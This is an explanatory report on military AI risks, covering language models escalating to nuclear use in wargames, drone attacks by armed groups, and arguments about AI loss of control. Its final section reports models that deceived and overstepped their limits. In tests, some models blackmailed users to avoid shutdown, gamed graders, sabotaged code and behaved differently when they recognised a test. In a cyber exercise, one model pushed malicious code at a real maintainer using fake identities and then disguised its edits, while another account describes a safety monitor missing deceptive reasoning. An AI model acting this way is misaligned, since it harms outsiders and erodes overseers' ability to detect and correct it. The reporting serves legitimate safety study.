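Language models can affect a war without controlling weapons, because officials may ask them to assess an enemy's intentions or draft options for a leader to choose from. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found similar results in 12 later models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

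In the most widely reported test, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action could differ from the announced intention.

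| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

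Payne's 95 per cent figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because it counts every action at or above the level of limited nuclear use, and two of the higher levels are only threats. King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats.

The percentage of games that include a nuclear strike also looks more alarming than the percentage of decisions that are nuclear strikes, because an average game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. A chance of about 9 per cent per decision would produce a strike in 95 per cent of games.

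### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the player who chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces, but the victory rules did not penalize civilian deaths. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory, whereas a real leader might gain a ceasefire by making one.

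The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat meant the end of their country and that they had to consider all options.

The program also caused accidents. When a model chose a nuclear threat or strike, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one that was one to three steps more violent, and it never substituted a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these were accidents of this kind, both involving GPT-5.2, and in the third Gemini chose it deliberately. Accidents can make a real crisis worse, but they are little evidence of what a model would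 recommend.

The scoring does not fully explain the models' behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time, and its restraint meant that it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that came with them. Even so, the result suggests that an AI adviser tested only in calm conditions may give quite different advice when time is running out.

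Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find it unsurprising that models escalate in war games. Models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie add that these games provide data about models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

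This objection is a convincing reason not to use the games to predict human wars. It is much less reassuring about AI advisers, because the advice a model gives an official reflects the tendencies it has learned, wherever they came from.

### Tests with more models and more questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test than Payne's games, though not a replication of them. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models written scenarios about crises and nuclear policy. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

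When no scoring system rewarded nuclear use, every model recommended it in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. A threat can also start a crisis, especially if the other side believes it.

The answers also varied when a question was repeated. All five attempts agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An official would have to ask several times to notice this, and even consistent advice is not necessarily good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

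The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in military doctrine. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so this test cannot show whether the models were more warlike than people. The researchers cite an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

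Other tests have changed the wording or the language:

- *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models into a dispute over Greenland. All of them escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, and instructions that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.
- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The only thing that varied was the language. As Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.
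- Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

Fitoussi's test was informal, but it suggests that newer models still have this sensitivity. A human adviser's judgment also depends on the country involved and how a superior phrases the question. But if many offices use the same model, they all share its biases, as drones running the same software do.

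Models also seem to answer differently when the question is about a real war. When asked about the fighting in Iran in March 2026, several models judged a nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats more plausible (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026). But they were predicting what governments would do, which is a different task from advising one.

Developers have replaced the models that Payne tested, so his percentages do not describe the current ones. New games would not necessarily show how prone current models are to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether escalation comes from the models or from the design of the games, and they propose repeated games that change one factor at a time, as Lin-Greenberg's did.

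Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that the model is safe to use. One problem Matlin lists arises when a language model also acts as referee. If the referee describes an ambiguous naval patrol as an attack, the players will respond as if attacked, and the game will escalate even if every player is cautious. A military that uses such games to write its war plans could build that error into the plans.

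### Early warning and nuclear decisions

Decisions about nuclear weapons could cause more deaths than any others that military AI might influence. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945, small by later standards, had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. Even the lower figure is more than four times the number of civilian deaths the UN had verified in Ukraine by June 2026. The United States and Russia each have thousands of nuclear weapons.

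A leader who fears losing the country's missiles before they can be launched may also have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. A missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. Faster analysis is therefore attractive, and it could save lives if it gave leaders more time to check.

But the low base rate that makes recognition software dangerous over a town is a far bigger problem for a nuclear warning system, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a nuclear attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, and the system always detects it but also raises a false alarm once every 10 years. Then about 99 in 100 alarms are false. If better software cuts false alarms to one a century, 10 in 11 alarms are still false.

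In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the satellites. An AI model assessing such an alarm would have no real example of a nuclear attack to learn from, so its developers would have to train it on simulations, and nobody could test it under real conditions. Automation bias might also make an officer less willing to overrule the model than Petrov was to dismiss the satellite alarm.

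AI could also make nuclear war more likely without any false alarm. Countries hide some of their nuclear weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them all. Experts convened by RAND warned that AI could undermine this protection by speeding up the analysis of sensor data, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). A government that believes an enemy can find its missiles has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, even if that belief is wrong, so exaggerated claims about AI could also be dangerous.

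Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Such promises rule out a machine that launches on its own, but they do not cover the software leaders use to understand what is happening. A president who orders a launch after reading a mistaken AI assessment is still formally in control.

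The LessWrong critique of Payne suggests using an AI that could object to a launch but never propose one. A mistaken objection would usually be far less deadly than a mistaken launch. But governments might not accept a system that an enemy could use to block their own launches. In RAND (2020), many experts worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. Governments would more easily accept an AI that could only request a second look at the evidence, not block an order, though a leader with minutes left to decide could ignore it.

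## Armed groups, terrorism and mass drone attacks

Rebel groups and drug gangs can now kill people from the air with drones. Armed groups in Colombia killed 21 people this way in the first five months of 2026. Most such groups kill far fewer people with drones than armies do. The greater fear is that autonomous drones will let a small group kill thousands at once, because it would no longer need a pilot for each weapon. Nobody has carried out such an attack, and experts have disagreed since 2017 about how plausible it is.

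### How drones reached armed groups

More than 100 states and dozens of armed groups have drones, according to McAvoy and colleagues' November 2026 review for the Norwegian Refugee Council. Counts of the armed groups vary widely. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, refers to 57, including some that use drones for purposes other than attacks. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* gives a figure of 469 from ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. ACLED includes militias, gangs and cartels, which probably explains much of the difference. These totals count a gang that has flown one drone the same as a rebel army that bombs police stations every week, so the numbers of attacks and deaths are a better guide to the danger.

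Most armed groups use commercial or homemade drones, which are cheap and easy to fly, while a few get better models from a friendly state (DIIS, *Non-state armed groups in the sky*). Learning to use them as weapons has also become easier. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Russian and Ukrainian fighters have spent four years publicly posting videos, advice and software, and that some have lent their expertise to other armed groups. Greenwood, who keeps a database of drone attacks on civilians, thinks this helped cause the sharp rise in such attacks since early 2024.

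### Recorded attacks and deaths

Colombia has some of the best figures. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of drone attacks there:

| Year | ACLED | Colombian defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

The ministry's total for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's, perhaps because soldiers report attacks that never reach the press. Both counts rose steeply, and ACLED found attacks in 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 the year before. The rise has continued, and the Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) counts 318 attacks by 1 October, or one every 20 hours. That rate would mean about 110 attacks in three months, but an NGO cited in El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) warned in December that the next three months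 could bring as many as 140.

Colombia's Ombudsman, a state human rights office, recorded 121 drone attacks from January to May 2026, up from 49 in the same months of 2025, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). The 2026 attacks killed 21 people and wounded 145. Most attacks target soldiers, police or rival groups, but civilians were nearly a third of the dead and wounded. Dominican Republic Post's *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (2026) adds that fear of drones has driven people from their homes and made it harder for others to farm or reach a clinic.

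Good casualty figures are scarce elsewhere in Latin America. Mexico's defence secretary said in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some soldiers, but gave no number. Criminal groups in the region use drones to fight security forces, carry contraband and intimidate communities, according to *Drones Fuel Criminal Arms Race in Latin America* (Jaramillo, 2025). *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes footage of a bomb falling towards security forces during a raid by some 2,500 police and soldiers.

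An al-Qaeda affiliate called JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents over three years in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). Islamic State's West African branch had carried out only ten drone attacks by then. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, quotes an estimate that drone incidents involving non-state groups in Africa are doubling or tripling every year. Colombia's record suggests that many of these incidents killed nobody.

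Two cases show that the toll can be much higher. The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan are also a non-state group, but they hold territory and fight like an army, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a small cell could do. The October 2023 attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, was possibly the deadliest single drone attack by an armed group. Syria's health ministry counted 89 dead, including 31 women and five children. Nobody claimed responsibility, so who did it remains uncertain.

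### The argument that killing would scale with money

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that the debate over whether machines recognise targets accurately has distracted people from a bigger danger. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A weapon that does not need a person to operate it can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter.
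2. Factories could eventually make such weapons in enormous numbers.
3. Because nobody has to supervise each one, their owner can send them all at once.
4. The number of people the owner can kill then depends mainly on how many weapons the owner can afford.

A group with 20 trained members and 1,000 drones could fly only 20 at a time if each drone needed a pilot, but all 1,000 if the drones chose their own targets. Recruiting and training 980 more pilots would be expensive, and any one of them might talk to the police. Autonomy would remove the need for these extra recruits, which has probably limited terrorist groups more than the price of equipment has.

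Russell also fears that the owner of these weapons could set them to kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or all members of an ethnic group, without destroying a building. An attacker could also go from killing ten people to killing 100,000 without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon. He compares the weapons with biological ones, which the United States renounced in 1969 partly because they could give many countries a cheap means of mass killing.

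To make the danger vivid, Russell helped create *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at a UN weapons meeting in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company presents a tiny quadcopter that recognises faces and kills. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. The Russian ambassador said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Little more than seven years later, Russia was using the V2U drone in combat, though it is much larger than the film's drones and nobody has shown that it recognises faces.

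Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for the film's drones now exists, and points to very small drones that can chase and kill mosquitoes. The mosquito drones are stronger evidence of agility than of the ability to find particular people who are hiding in a city while the police try to stop the drone.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He uses "swarm" to mean drones that work together, rather than many drones that happen to attack on the same day.

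Any definition of mass destruction needs a threshold, such as 1,000 casualties, and an attacker can pass it by adding drones. Kallenborn's example is the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. If every one of those had carried a bomb, he writes, they could certainly have caused mass casualties. But Intel's drones were flying rehearsed displays in an empty sky, which is much easier than finding and hitting people who are moving around.

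Swarms also cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Larger swarms are harder for people to control, so their owners have to rely on software that may confuse a rake with a rifle. This conflicts with Russell's fear of weapons that are good at picking out their victims, though the two concerns could both be right about different attackers. Poor software protects people more from a group that wants to murder one ethnic minority than from a group that wants to kill indiscriminately, because only the first group needs accurate recognition.

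Kallenborn notes that the damage from a mass drone attack would depend heavily on defences, and that there were few real cases to judge by when he wrote. The closest was in January 2018, when rebels in Syria attacked a Russian base with about ten crude drones. Russia claimed to have defeated the drones, while another group claimed they had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million. Both had reasons to lie. In a later piece, Kallenborn adds that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons.

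The number of people drones kill matters more for human safety than whether the drones are called weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn cites a review that found 20 definitions of that term within the US government alone, and a drone attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe whichever definition was used.

### Scharre's reply

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group behind the first American directive on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that people could build such drones. But Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes his reply at length, lists four other things that he thought the film wrongly assumed:

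- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction
- nothing can stop these drones
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks

Later events have weakened his objection about mass production the most. Ukraine has bought camera-guided drones by the million, and Russia has used autonomous Molniya drones in large numbers. The factories and designs for these drones now exist, though neither government intended them for massacring a city's population.

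Scharre was also too confident that states can keep advanced weapons from armed groups, because some states supply those weapons on purpose. Iran has armed the Houthis in Yemen with long-range drones, one of which killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. Scharre was more accurate about large coordinated attacks. In a follow-up in early 2018, he predicted more attacks like the one in Syria, which he said involved 13 drones. Armed groups have since made hundreds of drone attacks, but no known attack by a small group has come close to the scale in the film.

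He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and thought that no ban would prevent it, just as governments can't stop people from driving cars into crowds. A man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, about as many as the drones killed in Homs. Drones would make terrorism much deadlier only if they let attackers do considerably more than they already can with a vehicle.

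In January 2018, Russell and three co-authors replied to Scharre that an arms race in autonomous weapons "shifts power from nation-states" to groups that treaties and trade do not restrain, according to a blog post that quotes them, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Scharre has since accepted part of this argument. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he agreed that cheap drones relatively favour smaller forces, citing Ukraine, which crippled Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But he also said that the drones in Ukraine don't really cooperate, and that warfare with true swarms will probably develop over several decades.

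### What limits a mass attack

In simplified form, the number of people a mass attack kills is

deaths = N × a × k

where N is the number of drones launched, a the share that reach a victim, and k the average number of people killed by each drone that does. Russell's argument is about N. Most of the practical limits affect a and k.

**Payload and range.** The light explosive on a small drone keeps k low, and a heavier load shortens the drone's range. Bigger drones carry more but are more expensive and easier to detect, so increasing k tends to reduce N or a.

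Russell argues that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, because the army can send three. If the failures were independent, at least one of the three would work about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992). But copies of the same software share the same faults, so whatever makes one weapon fail may make all three fail.

The fictional arms dealer in *Slaughterbots* claims that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. The war in Ukraine suggests that drones would kill far fewer people. Ukraine bought 1.5 million camera-guided drones in 2024, and its general staff claimed that all weapons combined had killed or wounded about 430,000 Russian soldiers that year. Even if drones had caused all those casualties, that would be less than one for every three drones bought. Those drones had to get past jamming and armed soldiers, so they would do better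 against unprotected civilians, but the film's estimate assumes that almost every drone kills someone. A small group would also have to buy or build thousands of drones without attracting attention. Kallenborn notes in *Swarming Drones* that sustaining swarms requires a strong industrial base.

**Defences.** Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2019 that jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets all work against small drones to some extent. The article suggests that a massacre by swarm might work only once, as hijacking airliners with box cutters did in 2001. The first attack could still kill many people, but a long campaign would be less likely.

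Ukraine has spent years building those defences, but poorer places have very little. Colombia's government announced a $1.68 billion shield against drones in January 2026 but had not signed a contract by mid-November. Villagers in Cauca, where many of the country's attacks occur, can't count on the countermeasures that Scharre described. People at a street market almost anywhere can't count on them either, because a country can protect an airport or a parliament much more easily than every place where people gather.

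### Operation Spiderweb

A state carried out the best-known covert mass launch of drones. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The security service said the drones hit 41 aircraft, but US officials told Reuters that they hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those.

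The attack, which Ukraine called Operation Spiderweb, showed that distance from a front line no longer guarantees safety, even for some of a nuclear power's most valuable aircraft. Cheap drones did damage that would once have required bombers or cruise missiles. Russia's outward-facing air defences gave little protection against drones launched close by. A civilian target would have been easier to reach than a guarded base.

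But the operation required much more than cheap drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said it took more than eighteen months to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Ukraine also had a professional intelligence service, people working secretly inside Russia, and some of the most experienced drone crews in the world. Even so, by the American estimate, it used about six drones for each aircraft hit, and the aircraft were large, parked and in known positions.

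Zelensky's remark about pilots supports Russell's argument in one respect, because Ukraine needed 117 pilots for 117 drones and few terrorist groups could find that many. Software could reportedly help drones that lost their signal, but people had chosen the targets. Fully autonomous drones would have required fewer pilots, but Ukraine would still have had to acquire, hide and move the drones and keep the plan secret for a year and a half. Police and intelligence services usually catch terrorists during such preparation, so autonomy would not remove their best chance of stopping an attack.

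### Has an armed group used autonomous drones?

No non-state group is confirmed to have killed anyone with a drone that chose its own target. According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), non-state actors in Libya had received the Kargu, a drone that its maker advertised as having an autonomous mode. However, the UN panel's account was about forces on the side of Libya's recognised government, and the panel reported no deaths.

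Armed groups use some AI. An analyst quoted by Dutch Caribbean News says that offline AI tools can help drones in the Sahel avoid detection and jamming. Groups there also use AI to produce training material and propaganda. None of these uses requires a drone to select a target. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic caught writing software for an autonomous drone swarm came closer to that, but Anthropic reported no flights.

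An autonomous attack could have gone unnoticed, since a village in Mali or Cauca is unlikely to get the kind of investigation that followed the Zaporizhzhia strike. But armed groups have less reason than armies to automate, because a cheap drone with a human pilot works well enough where nobody jams the signal. If governments buy jammers in response to the present attacks, they will save lives now but also give armed groups the same reason Russia had to try autonomous drones.

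## Dangers to life from advanced AI itself

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Unlike a drone attack by an army or terrorists, it could kill people without anyone having decided to use force. No such death has been recorded. The fear is based on an argument about where AI is heading and, more recently, on how some models have behaved in tests.

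Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable.

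### Four premises

The argument for loss of control runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become more capable than people at most tasks, including planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. Training rewards them for high scores, which are not quite what their developers want.
3. The systems act on what they learned, even when it conflicts with their operators' intentions.
4. People cannot stop them.

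All four premises have to hold. Someone who gives each premise a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 6 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the result is about 41 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates for the conclusion.

Even if an AI took control, it might leave people alone. Those who expect it to kill people usually argue that people could interfere with what it was doing, or that it would use up things they need, such as land and energy. No experiment has tested whether an AI in control would kill people, and none could do so safely.

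The first premise already holds for some kinds of work. METR has measured models completing ever longer software tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was struck by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. But models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. In September, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers (*System Card*, 2026). The claim that AI will soon overtake people at most tasks is still an extrapolation.

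### Why a high score can teach the wrong lesson

The second premise has better support, because it follows from how training works. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which may be a person or another program, can only reward what it can check. If it gives a detected cheat no points, training still favours cheating whenever

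s × (1 − d) > h

where s is how often a cheat would pass if nobody looked for it, d the share of cheats the grader detects, and h how often an honest attempt succeeds. Suppose s is 90 per cent and h is 30 per cent. The grader then has to catch more than two-thirds of the cheats. If the task is so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5 per cent of the time, it has to catch more than 94 per cent. Harder tasks need better graders, and they are also the tasks on which people find it hardest to tell a good answer from a fake one.

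GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests fits this pattern. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued more generally in Toronto that producing answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals they intended. Developers can improve their graders, and Christiano expects that to help for the next few generations of models.

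A model might learn to cheat on tests and behave well everywhere else, so the third premise needs its own evidence. Some of it comes from invented scenarios, in which researchers found in 2025 that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Researchers often build such scenarios to tempt a model, so the results show what it can do under pressure but give little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use. An incident in July 2026 was harder to dismiss because the model's targets were real.

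### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. In a standard exercise, it asked them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To see the models' full abilities, the institute had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

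The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and it found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test was partly to blame. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and that faulty instructions in several runs made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. The testers had also given the model internet access, so it did not break out of its secure environment. But in some runs it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

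Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as a "persona", a character in the exercise. If this was simply a mistake, the incident looks more like a failure to recognise a real person than a disregard for people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

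After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even after 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent, and even 3 per cent is high for something the model was explicitly told not to do.

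The model's mistakes about the maintainer also favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had no access to the training process that might have produced it.

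That is good evidence for the third premise, at least for one model under pressure, but it is not evidence that Mythos 5 wanted power. Supporters of the loss-of-control argument reply that a desire for power is unnecessary, because a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and more money, computers or access would help with almost any task. Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer who was in the way of its task, and on this view a sufficiently capable system might resist its operators for the same reason.

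### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The figure was 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 per cent or less for the other four models, which included Anthropic's newer ones.

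The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2 per cent of trials, and its successors did so much more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's auditors have since found signs in 43 per cent of their test transcripts that Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this affect a choice. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of trials that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet than it was in the test.

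A much larger search suggests that serious cases are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others of similar severity. In all four, the testers had wrongly told the model that it had no internet connection.

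Nine in 43 and four in 481 million are hardly comparable, because the model had no chance to attack anyone in most of the scanned transcripts, while in the July exercise it had a hard task, an open connection and no filters. Safety depends on how often companies and armies will create conditions like those in the exercise, and they have reasons to do so as they give AI agents longer and harder jobs.

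### Whether people could stop it

The fourth premise has the least evidence, and the July incident mostly counts against it. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and only general network monitoring detected it, because nobody had built monitoring for the exercise itself. A more careful system might have avoided producing the traffic that led to its detection.

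Software that monitors a model's reasoning is another safeguard, but motivated reasoning makes it less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario for an AI takeover. In it, a large group of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the government. None of these steps has happened. Hinton thinks such a takeover might succeed because nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That is suggestive, but humans built AI systems, can copy them for study and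 can cut off their electricity, and controllers in nature rarely have these advantages.

Anthropic is more confident about today's models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from lesser faults. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Because the company is judging its own products, the increase is more informative than the rating itself. Anthropic's assessment doesn't contradict Christiano, who is mainly worried about systems that do not exist yet.

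### What armed machines would add

An AI system with only an internet connection could kill people, for instance by cutting the power to hospitals. It could not physically stop an engineer from walking into a data centre and disconnecting the system. It would have to pay, threaten or trick people to get them to do that, and any of them could refuse or call the police.

Autonomous weapons would remove that need. Whoever controls the software that activates them and sets their area and target profile can use them against anyone who comes to switch something off. A misaligned AI could get that control in two main ways. A government might give it control because an AI that commands thousands of drones can respond faster than a human staff, or the AI might tamper with the weapons' software before anyone uses it. Language models already write flight code, and the July incident was a clumsy attempt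 to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

Remotely operated drones would be much less useful to such a system, because it would have to convince hundreds of pilots that its orders were genuine and keep them convinced after they saw whom they were attacking.

### A small group with obedient machines

The same weapons could help a few people seize power, even if the AI controlling them is not misaligned and obeys orders perfectly. Leaders of a coup have always needed soldiers to carry it out and other soldiers to stand aside. In August 1991, an attempt by hardliners in Moscow to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

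Secrecy is also easier with fewer people. If, for illustration, each conspirator independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving the plan away, a plot of 100 people would stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time, and a plot of five 77 per cent of the time. Replacing officers with software could therefore help plotters keep a plan secret, even if the software fought no better than the officers did.

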